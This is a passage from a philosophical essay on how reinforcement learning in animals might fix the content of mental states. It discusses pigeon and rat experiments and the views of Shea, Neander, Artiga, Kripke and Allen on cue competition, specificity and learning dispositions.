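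The rule also needs a list of cues before it can assign strengths to them. We gave the pigeon a strength for red and one for triangular, but we could have added bright, closed and gred, an invented property that coincides with red until next New Year. The rule would then have divided the strength among all of them. A pigeon presumably has no detector for gred, but that is a fact about its senses, which the rule assumes. A strength of 0.75 measures how much red drives the pecking, and it doesn't follow that the pigeon's state is three quarters about red.

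### The same cues with different consequences

A cue's salience can depend on the outcome that follows it. In Garcia and Koelling's *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966), rats drank flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash of light and a click whenever they licked it. Some then became ill, and others received a shock. When the experimenters later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but drank the plain water that came with flashes and clicks. The rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

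Both groups had experienced the taste, the flash and the click together, so neither the pairing nor a single set of saliences can explain the difference. Rats are apparently predisposed to associate tastes with illness and sights and sounds with pain, presumably because tastes have usually been better signs of poison. To model this with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, we would need a separate salience for each combination of cue and outcome.

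Something similar happens with lights and tones. In an experiment whose abstract is reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, pigeons pressed a treadle while a tone and a light were on together. The light gained most of the control over pressing when pressing brought food, and the tone did when pressing prevented a shock. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning*, review research of this kind and argue that the difference depends on whether the reinforcement has made the combined signal relatively good or bad for the animal, not simply on whether food or shock is used.

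Either way, the evolution of the species helps determine which of two coinciding cues a learner picks up. This suits defenders of teleosemantics, who already hold that evolution gives states functions. It fits less well with the view that learning can produce contents by itself. If the sick rats' learned state represents the taste and not the flash, that is partly because of how their ancestors evolved.

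### Harnad's reply to Fodor

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks such experiments are enough to answer Fodor's argument about coextensive properties. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, he considers a pigeon that has learned to respond to a green triangle and not to things that are neither green nor triangular. He proposes finding out what it learned by showing it something green that is not a triangle, or a triangle of another colour. In the longer *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), he accepts that training alone does not reveal which feature the animal is using, but calls separating correlated variables "perfectly normal science".

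He is right that there is something to discover, and Reynolds's two birds illustrate this well. The test also requires no appeal to the trainer's intentions. Its main complication is that testing also trains the animal. A bird can learn from an unrewarded test that the element brings no food, or from a rewarded one that it does. Kamin dealt with this by reporting only the result of the first test trial. Castro and colleagues gave their pigeons food on test trials whichever choice they made, so that the birds would not learn from the food that one choice was correct.

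But Harnad's parallel between learning and evolution equates two different questions. He says further experiments show which trait *caused* the animals to survive and reproduce in the case of evolution, and which feature the animal is *using* in the case of learning. The matching question about learning would be which feature caused the pecks to bring food, and we would answer it by testing whether the apparatus delivers food for pecks at a green circle, not whether the pigeon pecks at one. A decorrelated trial can show what controls the pigeon's pecking without showing what the rewards depended on, and the producer and consumer views differ on which of the two matters.

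Harnad also concedes more to Fodor about learning than about evolution. He thinks rewards do not explain most behaviour, and that we cannot explain even learning by trial and error until someone describes the internal design of a learner that could do it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a small step towards such a description. Its predictions depend on the learner's design as well as on the rewards, as with the two imaginary pigeons.

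### Two birds with one history

If different animals can learn different things from the same rewards, it is hard to see how the rewards could fix what their states represent. The argument is as follows:

1. Two birds have the same reinforcement history.
2. Red controls the first bird's pecking, and triangular shape controls the second bird's.
3. If reinforcement history fixes content, the states that make the two birds peck have the same content.
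4. If the content of a state is the property that controls the behaviour it guides, the two states have different contents.
5. So either reinforcement history does not fix content, or content is not the property that controls behaviour.

A defender of both claims might deny that any two birds satisfy the first premise. Reynolds's birds had the same schedule but pecked and got food at different moments. Castro and colleagues' pigeons had all served in other studies, and each saw the rings in a random order. These small differences could matter because a few early rewards can determine which cue gains more strength and then blocks learning about the other.

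This is a good reason not to treat Reynolds's experiment as a proof. But for the argument to work, two such birds only have to be possible, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives an example. The pigeon with saliences of 0.3 and 0.1 and the pigeon with 0.1 and 0.3 can go through identical trials, starting from zero strength for both cues, and finish with opposite preferences. If their saliences differ because of their genes, even a more detailed record of their rewards will not reveal the difference.

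The second premise is also open to challenge. Wilkie and Masson's second test suggests that an apparently neglected cue may still have some control, and each of the two imaginary pigeons keeps a strength of 0.25 for its weaker cue. Kamin never found a rat that completely ignored either the light or the noise after learning about both together from the start. So two real birds may differ only in how strongly each cue controls their behaviour. The combination of claims would still fail, because identical histories would go with different patterns of control, but the second bird's state would be hard to describe. If content is whatever controls behaviour, and red and triangular both do, the content might be "triangular", "red and triangular", or something for which there is no ordinary word.

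Supporters of the producer view can accept that history fixes content only together with facts about each bird's senses and brain. On their view, the rewards strengthened a state that responds to red in the first bird and a state that responds to triangles in the second, so the contents differ. The view has the odd implication that when the first bird in Reynolds's tests pecks at a plain red key and gets nothing, its state is correct because the key is red, just as the rat's was when it bit the red bead.

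Supporters of the consumer view can accept the other option. Pecking succeeded for both birds in the same circumstances, so their states have the same content, whatever it is, and the birds recognise those circumstances by different signs. Similarly, one vervet might recognise eagles by their outline and another by the way they glide, and we would still say that both were calling about eagles. If the content is "food is available here", the first bird would be mistaken when it pecked a plain red key, and so would the second when it pecked a triangle on black.

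A drawback of this view is that content no longer explains everything the birds do. The two states have the same content, yet one makes its bird peck at a red circle and the other does not. To predict which bird will peck, a psychologist has to know what each one responds to as well as what its state represents. We also cannot tell from the birds' shared success whether the content is "red", "triangular" or "food is available here". Pecks brought food in the red-triangle periods because Reynolds had set the schedule that way, and in training the colour and the shape marked those periods equally well.

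## Specificity: the property the reward depends on

We can put a number on the contingency between a property F and a reward by taking the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = Pr(reward | F) − Pr(reward | not F)

The measure is 1 if the reward comes whenever F is present and never otherwise, and 0 if F makes no difference to the chance of reward. It is negative if the reward is less likely when F is present.

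In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear*, Rescorla (1968) tested whether learning depends on contingency or only on the number of pairings. Like Kamin, he used shocks and measured fear by how much a signal reduced rats' bar-pressing. In his first experiment, 24 rats heard a two-minute tone 12 times a session for five sessions. One group received shocks at random times, whether or not the tone was on. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tone, so the two groups received the same number of shocks during the tone on average. A third group received shocks at random times, but only as many in total as the second group. Only the second group came to fear the tone.

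His second experiment varied both probabilities across ten groups of eight rats. Rats with a 0.4 chance of shock in every two-minute period, whether or not the tone was on, showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 0.1 chance during the tone and none outside it were considerably more afraid, although they received far fewer shocks during the tone. Fear rose with the probability of shock during the tone and fell with the probability of shock outside it. This pattern is consistent with ΔP, but it does not show that fear is proportional to ΔP.

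Contingency does not help with Garson and Papineau's rat, however, because everything red in its environment was edible and nothing else was. The chance of food from a bite was 1 for red things and 0 for everything else, so ΔP is 1 for "red", and also for "edible" and "not blue".

### Changing one property at a time

Two properties with the same contingency can play different roles in producing the reward. We can identify each one's role by imagining a change to one while the other stays the same. The rat has to bite in every imagined case, because we want to know whether the bite would produce the reward.

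| What the rat bites | Does it get food? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary red berry | Yes |
| An edible berry that someone has dyed blue | Yes |
| A red berry with wax in place of its flesh | No |
| An ordinary blue thing | No |

The food reward depends on edibility, not colour. We can call a reward *specific* to a property if changing that property, while keeping the response and the other candidate properties fixed, would change whether the reward comes. This applies the idea behind Sober's muffled heart to the thing the animal acts on instead of to one of its organs.

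Keeping the bite fixed matters because colour can also affect whether the rat eats. A trained rat might ignore the blue berry and go hungry. But colour does this by affecting whether the rat bites, whereas edibility affects what the bite achieves.

Suppose that a rat in a laboratory box gets food for pressing a bar only when a red light is on, and that the pellets are always edible. Whether the reward is specific to red depends on how the box works. If the programme reads a colour sensor pointed at the lamp, a blue filter over the lamp would stop the food, and the reward is specific to red. If instead a single command both switches on the red lamp and connects the bar to the hopper, the filter would change the colour of the light but the rat would still get its pellets. In that case the reward is specific to the command, and the red light is only a sign of it.

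Reynolds's pigeons seem to have been in the second situation, so if specificity determines content, both birds' states would mean something like "pecks work now" rather than "red" or "triangular".

### What counts as success

The consumer view already uses this kind of dependence, because it identifies content with the condition that makes behaviour succeed. But it needs a restricted notion of success. If the aim of biting is survival, a bite succeeds only if the berry is edible, the rat's stomach is healthy and no hawk is about to strike. It is absurd to include all of that in the content of S1's activation.

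Papineau restricts the aim by appealing to *specific functions*, an idea he takes from Neander. A heart pumps blood, which helps to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive. Only pumping is specific to the heart, because oxygen may fail to circulate when the heart is working well but the lungs are not. The specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has performed that function even if a damaged stomach makes the water useless. A state that guides a thirsty animal therefore represents conditions that matter for getting water. Likewise, a state that guides a hungry rat represents conditions that matter for getting food, so hawks are irrelevant to its content.

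Papineau also excludes lucky successes. A thirsty monkey heads for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and drinks from a pool it finds halfway there. Its belief that there was water in the stream was false and did not perform its own function. Learning complicates this example, because the drink may make the monkey more likely to go that way again. If the pool is still there on later trips, the rewards depend on the pool, and it becomes hard to maintain that the state guiding the monkey is still about the stream.

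J. T. Whyte's *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) uses reinforcement to define success. In Whyte's theory, a belief that P is a state that combines with desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. This explains the contents of beliefs only if we already know what the desires are for, so Whyte begins with basic desires, such as a desire to eat cherries. Roughly, a basic desire is for an outcome that would make the desire go away and strengthen the behaviour that led to it. A blow to the stomach may stop someone wanting cherries, but it will not make her repeat whatever led to the blow. In the rat's case, food ends hunger and strengthens biting, so hunger is a desire for food. S1's activation then means that there is food here.

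Whyte noticed that fulfilment and reinforcement can each occur without the other. If someone secretly puts cherries in a woman's handbag, she has the cherries she wanted, but this strengthens none of her behaviour. If she eats a perfect imitation, her behaviour is strengthened although she wanted real cherries. He therefore adds that the outcome must go on satisfying the desire and strengthening the behaviour however much her perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this is circular, because we cannot say which changes are improvements without knowing what she wants. We could define improvement neutrally, as the ability to tell more things apart, but then the theory depends on what she would like if she could taste the acidity of each cherry to several decimal places, which may not be what she wants now.

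Whyte tries to explain the contents of beliefs in terms of basic desires, and the contents of all other desires in terms of beliefs. The philosopher Jake Chandler objects that a belief can combine with many desires, so working out its content from success requires the contents of all of them, including those the theory has not yet explained. This is a serious objection to a theory of human belief, but it matters much less for the rat, whose learned state serves only hunger.

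### Shea's rule

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, considers how a whole system produces its results, rather than focusing on a single consumer. The results that matter are its *task functions*, which for an animal are outcomes that it produces robustly, in a range of circumstances, and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the animal's own survival has helped to stabilise. An internal state represents a condition if the two correlate and their correlation plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system achieves its task functions.

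The requirement of an unmediated role favors "edible" over "red" as the content of S1. The activation of S1 correlates with red things, but this explains how the rat got fed only if we add that the red things were edible. The correlation with red therefore plays a mediated role. The correlation with edible things explains the feeding without this addition, so S1 represents something edible.

Shea also offers a fallible test. We ask which correlation would most improve the system's chances of achieving its task functions if it were stronger, and most reduce them if it were weaker. Suppose the rat leaves its cage for a field where it meets 100 red things, 90 of them edible, and 100 blue things, 10 of them edible. S1 becomes active, and the rat bites, at 90% of the red things and 10% of the blue things, with the same rates for edible and inedible things of each color. The first row of this table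 shows the results, and the other two rows each show what would happen if S1 were perfectly reliable about one property.

| What S1's activation follows | Bites that bring food | Wasted bites |
|---|---|---|
| Red, with some errors | 82 | 18 |
| Red, without error | 90 | 10 |
| Edible, without error | 100 | 0 |

In the field, improving the match with edible things helps more than improving the match with red things, and the test works because the two properties no longer coincide there. In the original cage all and only the red things were edible, so improving one match would have improved the other by exactly the same amount. The only basis for picking one property over the other in the cage is the rule itself, which relies on a claim about why the rat got fed.

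One of Shea's examples involves rewards for judging number. Human brains seem to have a single register in the parietal cortex whose activity rises with the number of things a person sees or hears. Shea supposes that people learn, for money, to report how many dots they have seen by pressing a button that many times, and how many tones they have heard by moving a slider. The register's activity also correlates to some extent with other features, such as the total surface area of the dots. If the money depended on number, the register's correlation with number explains their successes on its own.

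The reward alone does not settle whether the register means "number of dots" during one task and "number of tones" during the other, or number in general during both. Shea prefers number in general because we can better explain how people do the tasks and compare dots with tones if one register serves both tasks and a separate one indicates the kind of item. The rat's S1 has only one use, so nothing like this could refine its content.

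Shea's rule also gives an answer to Stich's puzzle about the box in which switch A turned on a light and closed a second switch, B, which connected the bar to the food. The correlation with the light explains the rat's success only given that B closed at the same time, so the state apparently means that B is closed, or that the bar is connected. Shea's treatment of evolution counts against the simpler content "pressing will bring food". He rejects "something that will promote fitness" as the content of a frog's state because it restates the frog's success instead of explaining it, and "pressing will bring food" seems to do the same for the rat. It is odd to credit a rat with a state about wiring, but "connected" need not involve how switches work, any more than "edible" involves the chemistry of digestion.

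### Neander's reasons for "red"

Neander could accept all these claims about what the reward depended on and still hold that S1's activation represents "red".

One of Neander's reasons, as Garson and Papineau report, is that nothing in the rat has malfunctioned when it bites a red plastic bead. Another concerns *response functions*, which are functions of doing something in response to a particular stimulus. The pineal gland, for instance, has the function of producing melatonin when the light dims. A thing can respond only to what affects it, and the berry's food value does not affect N1. Neander also thinks such contents are more useful to neuroscientists, and supports this with a detailed study of research on how toads catch prey.

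Shea replies that a system can misrepresent without malfunctioning, because it can work exactly as it should in an environment unlike the one that shaped it and still get things wrong. He also thinks the research on toads supports him. Scientists ask how the toad tracks *prey*, and this question makes sense only if what the toad represents can differ from the features it uses to detect prey. Finally, he thinks contents like "red" explain failure badly. If a toad's states represent only small dark moving things, and it moves to a place full of such things that are not flies, it will do badly even though all its states are correct.

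Shea's last point is not decisive. Neander can say that the toad correctly detected small dark things and did badly because they were not food there, which seems a good explanation. Her view also better explains why the rat passes by a blue berry that happens to be edible. The rat's state responds to red things, and the content "edible" does not explain why the rat leaves the berry.

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski supports Neander's side. In it, creatures called kimus like the red of the sun and climb hills at dusk to see it, which keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. It seems strange to say that a kimu's state represents a place without snorfs when no living kimu has ever met one. Shea accepts this result for creatures as simple as those he discusses, and gives little weight to intuitions about them. But the example is a weaker objection to accounts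 that base content on learning. The kimus that met snorfs died, while the rat that bit the berries learned from doing so. The food value of the berries affected that rat and strengthened S1, even though it did not affect N1.

For content that comes from rewards, the consumer view seems to have a further advantage. N1 already responded to red before the rat had any rewards, so if S1's activation means "red", learning has connected an old content to feeding rather than produced a new one. Garson and Papineau say that learning creates new representations on either view. It may, since S1's activation could be a new state with the same content as N1's. But on the producer view, this rat's rewards do not help it represent anything new to its species.

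Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, thinks that theories that start only from useful properties give contents that are too demanding, such as "fertile mate that will not die before reproducing", and that theories that start only from detectable properties give contents that are too close to the senses. He concludes that content must involve a structure that includes both sorts of property and whatever explains why they occur together. For the rat, this might be a kind of berry, which is both red and edible because of the way it grows.

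### Edible, sweet or calorific

Even if the reward-based answer is right, "edible" is still a loose description. The berries also contained sugar, tasted sweet and supplied calories, and the reward might have depended on any of these properties.

Researchers have tested sweetness and calories separately as rewards. In *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (1950), Sheffield and Roby found that hungry rats would learn to run and to choose the correct arm of a maze for water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no calories. Even if the rats had learned earlier in life that sweet things are food, it was the sweet taste that strengthened their behaviour in the experiment. *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), by de Araujo and colleagues, studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar solution to water, and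 to prefer the place where they had drunk it, but they developed no preference for the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. Calories also raised their dopamine levels.

So either property can be rewarding without the other, which causes trouble for specificity. If a normal rat's berries are both sweet and calorific, the bite would still be rewarding if we removed either property. When we change them one at a time, the reward therefore seems to depend on neither, although a berry with neither would bring no reward. The reward might be smaller with only one property, but that would show that both matter and would not help us choose between them.

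The property the reward depends on also varies with the learner. If a mouse that cannot taste sweetness ate the same berries on the same occasions, its rewards would depend on calories alone. A list of the berries each animal ate would not show this difference, so we would need to know what strengthens behaviour in each animal.

Theories of success disagree about whether a rat that has learned from berries succeeds when it bites a red saccharin pellet. If evolution sets the aim of hunger, and the aim is nourishment, the bite fails and the rat's state was wrong. If the aim is whatever strengthens biting, as Garson and Papineau's treatment of addiction suggests, the bite succeeds. Shea allows functions that come from evolution and functions that come from learning. He discusses a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres, which gives it a new task function that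 does nothing for its survival or reproduction. He admits that the two kinds of function may conflict in such cases. His theory may therefore give the rat's state two contents in the saccharin case and no rule for choosing between them.

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) suggests another way to find the right level of detail. A pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things, pecks at a scarlet triangle. The cause that is *proportional* to the peck, containing enough to produce it and no unnecessary detail, is that the triangle was red. "Scarlet" seems too specific, since she would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at green.

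Yablo's example concerns the cause of a peck, but we can apply the same test to the reward. The rat's berries may have contained fructose, but glucose would have fed the rat just as well, so "contains fructose" is too specific. "Contains plant matter" is too general, because bark would not have fed the rat. The test seems a good way to exclude contents that are much too specific or much too general. Suppose a pigeon only ever got food for pecking scarlet things. On this test, whether the rewards were for scarlet or for red depends on what else would have opened the hopper, which is the right kind of answer.

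The test does less well on sweetness and calories, because the proportional cause of the rat's rewards was that the berries were sweet *or* calorific. Shea thinks disjunctive properties are generally poor candidates for causal explanations, and he uses this to resist contents such as "fly of species one, two or three". He can group those species as flies, but no obvious natural kind contains both saccharin and flavourless starch, and "whatever rewards the rat" only restates that the reward came.

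*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* proposes that a state represents the property that best explains why the others occur together. Artiga begins with the properties that explain the behaviour's success. He excludes those that mattered only because they caused the animal's state, which rules out "red". Among the rest, he looks for underlying mechanisms. For instance, honeybees cool their nests with water, and it matters to them that water is liquid, evaporates and cools. Water has these properties because it is H₂O, so the bee's state represents H₂O. The same reasoning gives an attractive answer for the rat. The berries were both sweet and calorific because they contained sugar, so the rat's state represents sugar.

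This answer is more definite than "sweet or calorific", but it can make the rat's state false even when its behaviour succeeds. Suppose the rat bites a red lump of starch, which has calories but no sugar. The bite nourishes the rat and strengthens its behaviour, yet on this answer its state was false. Shea makes a similar objection to Artiga and others. He imagines a frog that finds the small pools it spawns in by recognising the pitcher plants that hold them. The plant explains why the signs the frog uses go together, but the frog would spawn just as successfully in a similar pool elsewhere, so Shea thinks its state is about water.

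Artiga might reply that the plant is not one of the properties that explain the frog's success, so his method would never consider it. That may deal with the frog, but sugar clearly did help to explain why the rat's bites succeeded, so the starch remains a problem. His method also needs a connection between the properties, and when an experimenter dyes pellets red, no mechanism in the pellets connects their colour with their food value. When a dragonfly eats mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers, Artiga accepts a slightly disjunctive content, because no one kind of insect explains the whole set.

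Shea can also get a finer content than "edible" by considering the animal's other states. A frog, for example, has separate states that guide it to other prey. If all of them meant "object worth eating", the theory would leave out their different contributions, so Shea prefers a content that mentions flies. If the rat also has a learned state for brown seeds, S1's activation should mean "edible berry" rather than just "edible thing". This helps separate berries from seeds, but not sugar from calories. Even for the frog, Shea leaves open whether the state means "fly" or "flying nutritious object".

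### Images, beads and rabbits

Specificity deals best with the distality problem, because once the rat has bitten, the food depends on the berry and not on the berry's image. The remaining rival to the food was the burst of dopamine that follows it, and Shea suggests how to set it aside. If people keep touching a green circle because it earned them money, the money explains why they touch it, and why money strengthens their behaviour is a separate question. Likewise, we can explain the rat's biting by the food and treat dopamine as part of a separate question about why food strengthens biting. This argument allows us to stop at the food but does not quite show that we have to.

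Specificity also improves on the account of the pigeon that got food for pecking at 95 grains of wheat and five beads. If the five pecks at beads brought food only because the hopper had jammed open, they would have brought food whatever was behind the window, so the food did not depend on the beads. We can therefore set the beads aside without comparing how much each group contributed to learning. Shea similarly says that a lucky reward does not begin to create a function if it has no systematic explanation. But if the trainer deliberately fed the pigeon for pecking at beads, the reward did depend on what the pigeon pecked, and we must again ask how much five rewards should count against 95. So specificity solves the disjunction problem when the extra cases were accidents, but not when they were a small, genuine part of the training.

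Specificity only partly solves the coextension problem. It separates "red" from "edible" in the cage, provided we want the property the reward depended on and not the one the rat's eyes responded to. It does not separate sweetness from calories when either would have been enough for the reward. It is also no better than Sober's reply at separating rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

Even where the appeal to specificity succeeds, it covers only what reward the rat would have received for biting a blue-dyed berry or a wax one. It leaves out what the rat would have done when it met them and how its behaviour would have changed afterwards. Two rats whose rewards depended on the same property could differ in both respects.

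## Learning dispositions: what the learner would do if the properties came apart

A theory of content could ask how the learner would behave if redness and food value did not occur together, rather than what the reward depended on. The answer would be one of the learner's *learning dispositions*, the ways it would respond, or revise its responses, in situations it has not met. On this proposal, the activation of S1 means "red" if the rat would respond to colour when the two properties were separated, and "edible" if it would respond to food value. Nobody has to run such a trial, because the proposal needs only a fact about what would happen in one.

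Suppose someone offers the trained rat a red wax bead and an edible berry dyed blue. What the rat "goes by" can be understood in at least three ways. The *first-response version* of the proposal considers what the rat does when it first meets these things, before any feedback. The *revision version* considers what it does once it has had time to learn from the results. The *self-correction version*, which draws on Colin Allen's work on animal concepts, requires the rat to notice its own mistakes and, as a result, get better at telling things apart. All three concern the learner after training, whereas Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period concerned the effect a bead would have had during training.

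### The first response

The rat will presumably bite the bead and ignore the berry, since it finds food by sight and cannot see food value. The first-response version therefore assigns the content "red", as the producer view does. It also assigns "red" to one of Reynolds's two pigeons and "triangular" to the other.

This version excludes gred and similar contrived properties. Nothing in the rat's eyes is set to change at New Year, so in January it would bite red things and not blue ones. This version cannot distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because a dog could never meet one without the other.

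However, an animal's first response can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Rats are wary of new things, so the rat might refuse the bead because it is unfamiliar, not because it lacks food value. Fodor remarks that reinforcement could select a mental state only if it could "see through" the mechanisms that turn the state into behaviour. An experimenter who wants to infer content from a first response has the same difficulty.

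The first response need not follow a simple sensory property either. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, propose an experiment on vervet mothers whose infants have recently died. The experimenters would play a recording of the dead infant's distress call from a hidden speaker. In the mother's experience, that call has always come from a living infant, so the recording is a decorrelated trial. She might look towards the speaker as she used to, search in agitation, or carry on with what she was doing. Allen and Hauser think the last result would be the most informative. Infants rarely leave the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who thought hers was only missing ought to search. If she ignores the call, and her response has changed too quickly for unanswered calls to have weakened it, something other than the sound is guiding her. They admit that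 a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she may not have heard the call.

The mother can respond to more than the call because she has other information, for example from seeing a leopard take the infant. The rat looking at a bead has information only about the bead's colour and shape.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

Saul Kripke raised the best-known objection to dispositional theories of meaning in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's past answers all fit both operations, just as the rat's berries were all both red and gred. A dispositional theorist would reply that the person meant "plus" because he would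 have answered 125 if asked.

Kripke has several objections to this reply. People have only finitely many dispositions, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Some people are also disposed to make mistakes, for example by forgetting to carry. If their dispositions determined what they mean by "plus", they would mean some odd operation for which their wrong sums are right. More generally, what someone means by "plus" determines what he *ought* to answer, while his dispositions determine only what he *will* answer.

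The rat's finite abilities are a minor problem for the dispositional account, because nobody expects the rat's state to cover berries too distant to see. Its mistakes are more serious. If the rat would bite brown berries in dim light, that is one of its dispositions too, so the first-response version assigns its state the content "red, or brown in dim light", which is the disjunction problem again.

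A natural answer is to count only the dispositions that appear in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how causal theories use this idea. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean the tree lived twelve years if the weather was normal, but a terrible season might leave no ring. Similarly, a theory can exclude mental states caused by LSD or an electrode, and responses to animals seen from a mile away in fog. The encyclopedia warns that attempts to pick out the right causes tend to bring in assumptions about meaning.

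The content we assign to the rat's state depends on which conditions we count as normal. If normal conditions are good light and a clear view, the rat bites red things and nothing else, and its state means "red". If they also include a chance to sniff and lick before biting, the rat may reject the bead and accept the dyed berry, and by the same reasoning its state means "edible". Both sets of conditions are ordinary for a rat, and our choice between them would depend on whether we already thought the state was about colour or food.

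Choosing the conditions in which the rat learned is less arbitrary. If the rat always bit on sight and in daylight while learning, then biting a brown berry at dusk is an error, because the conditions differ from those in which rewards strengthened S1. But then which responses are correct depends on the rat's history, which the dispositions were supposed to replace. This choice also still counts the rat's response to the bead in daylight as correct.

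Another objection comes from the replies to critics in the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, where Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini recall an argument from the 1950s that if it is true by definition that people raise their arms when they want to, then wanting to cannot be what causes them to. They use it against Sober's definition of "selection for", but it also applies here. If meaning "red" *consists in* being disposed to bite red things, it seems empty to explain a bite by saying that the state means "red". A defender can fairly reply that something in the brain underlies the disposition and causes the bite, much as a glass breaks because of the structure that makes it fragile. But then the brain structure explains the bite, and the content adds little.

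### Learning from the results

The revision version allows for mistakes, because the rat can change its behavior in response to the results. Suppose it meets beads and dyed berries every day for a month. It gets no food from the beads and stops biting them, and if it tries the dyed berries, it learns to eat those too. By the end it bites what feeds it, so on this version the learned content is "edible" and the early bites at beads were errors.

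But that month is only one way the properties could have been separated. Training with red triangles left the imaginary pigeon with strengths of 0.75 for red and 0.25 for triangular. Unrewarded trials with a plain red key, alternating with rewarded red triangles, moved control to the triangle. If the unrewarded key shows a triangle on black instead, the strength of red rises towards 1 and that of triangular falls towards 0. So the revision version gives "triangular" for the first experiment and "red" for the second. After feedback, the pigeon will follow whichever property the food follows, so we have to choose that property before the version gives an answer.

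Fodor similarly suggests that selection for snapping at flies implies that, in a world where most small dark things were metal pellets, frogs that snap at flies would do well and frogs that snap at anything small and dark would do badly. In a footnote, he adds that this presumably fails in worlds where the pellets are edible, so the comparison has to be with *nearby* worlds. He concedes that such claims depend mostly on the word "nearby", which usually goes unexplained.

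The pigeon might find one of the two experiments easier, and this could show what it had learned. We can calculate the difference in the example, counting trials in pairs of one rewarded red triangle and one unrewarded single cue. When food follows red, the strength of triangular drops below 0.1 after 12 pairs. When food follows the triangle, the strength of red takes 30 pairs to fall that far. A defender of the revision version could say that the pigeon's state means "red" because red requires less relearning.

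This gives an answer, but most of the difference comes from the starting strengths. If both had started at 0.5, with the saliences unchanged, the figures would have been 21 and 23. The speed of relearning mainly shows which cue already controlled the pigeon's pecking, which a single test with each cue, before any feedback, would also have shown.

Alternatively, we could keep fixed whatever the reward depended on in training. Food nourished the rat and wax would not have, so the relevant experiment is one in which edible things nourish it and red things need not. The revision version then gives "edible", but that result comes from specificity. The learner's dispositions only limit what its state could mean. If a pigeon could never learn to tell beads from wheat, for example, its state could not mean "wheat".

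What the rat would learn also depends on what it would try. A rat that bites only red things learns that red beads are inedible, because it bites them and goes hungry, but it never learns that blue berries are edible, because it never bites one. Left to itself in a field containing both, it would end up biting only red edible things. This is the only test that clearly favours "red edible thing", which Garson and Papineau mentioned in passing. The rat stops improving too early, a tendency that *What Darwin Got Wrong* finds in Skinner's theory. But if someone put blue berries in its mouth until it learned to eat them, the same rat would end up with the content "edible". Scrooge, by contrast, can work out without trying it that he would be richer if he stopped heating the office.

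### Revealing a content or replacing it

Even if we settle which experiment to imagine, the rat's behaviour at the end of it may not show what its state meant at the beginning. With enough trials, an experimenter could train the rat to bite only blue things. This would not show that S1's activation had meant "blue" all along, because the training would have changed what the rat had learned. Likewise, if the rat stops biting beads, its state may have changed from meaning "red" to meaning "red and not shiny".

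The number of trials an animal needs to adjust its behavior depends on how fast it learns, which has no obvious connection with what its state is about. A rat that stops eating beads after three bites and a rat that stops after 30 may have started with the same content. This is an objection to using the number of trials to decide whether training revealed the content the animal already had, as a quick adjustment is supposed to do, or replaced it, as a long retraining is.

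People can often settle the question by treating their earlier response as a mistake. Someone who called a mule a donkey and then learns the difference may say that he was wrong. Someone who learns that a club has changed its rules will not say that he was wrong to follow the old ones. Both people change their behaviour, but only the first judges his earlier behaviour by a standard he already had. The self-correction version is attractive because, if an animal could do something similar, its revisions would be evidence of the content it had before them.

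### Allen's criterion

Colin Allen's *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) argues that tests of whether an animal can sort things into kinds are not enough to show that it has a concept, and that researchers should look for signs that it monitors its own errors. On Allen's criterion, it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if:

1. it systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not X;
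2. it can detect some of its own errors in telling them apart;
3. it can learn to tell them apart better because it can detect those errors.

Allen thinks that an animal that meets these conditions must have an internal standard that is independent of how things look at the moment, because otherwise it would have nothing to compare its response with. He offers the conditions as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as a definition of having one. He compares them to blood on someone's socks, which can be a good reason to suspect him of murder, although murder doesn't consist in having bloody socks.

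Harvester ants seem to fail the criterion. Allen and Hauser, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson, report that workers carry dead nestmates to the refuse pile, recognising them by chemicals that corpses give off. The workers will do the same with almost any inoffensive object daubed with oleic acid, including a living ant. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants can recognise dead ants but do not recognise them *as* dead. People also make mistakes about death, for instance when a drug makes someone seem dead, but afterwards they are more careful about what they take as evidence. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they no longer treat the lack of a pulse as conclusive.

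If the ants would never change their behavior, however many live "corpses" struggled, then the first-response and revision versions both give their state the content "smells of oleic acid", since the ants would respond the same way after a thousand trials as after one. On both versions, an ant that throws out a living sister has made no error. Allen's criterion gives no ground for crediting the ants with a concept of death, though they may still have a simpler representation, since Allen and Hauser hold that an animal can have internal representations without concepts. The consumer view gives "dead nestmate", presumably because removing corpses protects the nest from disease, and it counts removing the living ant as an error even though the ants will never learn from it. That seems the most natural description of what went wrong, which suggests that an animal can misrepresent without being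 able to correct itself.

The rat does better, apparently meeting all three conditions with "edible" as X. It can tell edible things from inedible ones fairly well. When it bites a bead, it notices by taste what it missed by sight and spits the bead out. Later it learns to avoid shiny red things.

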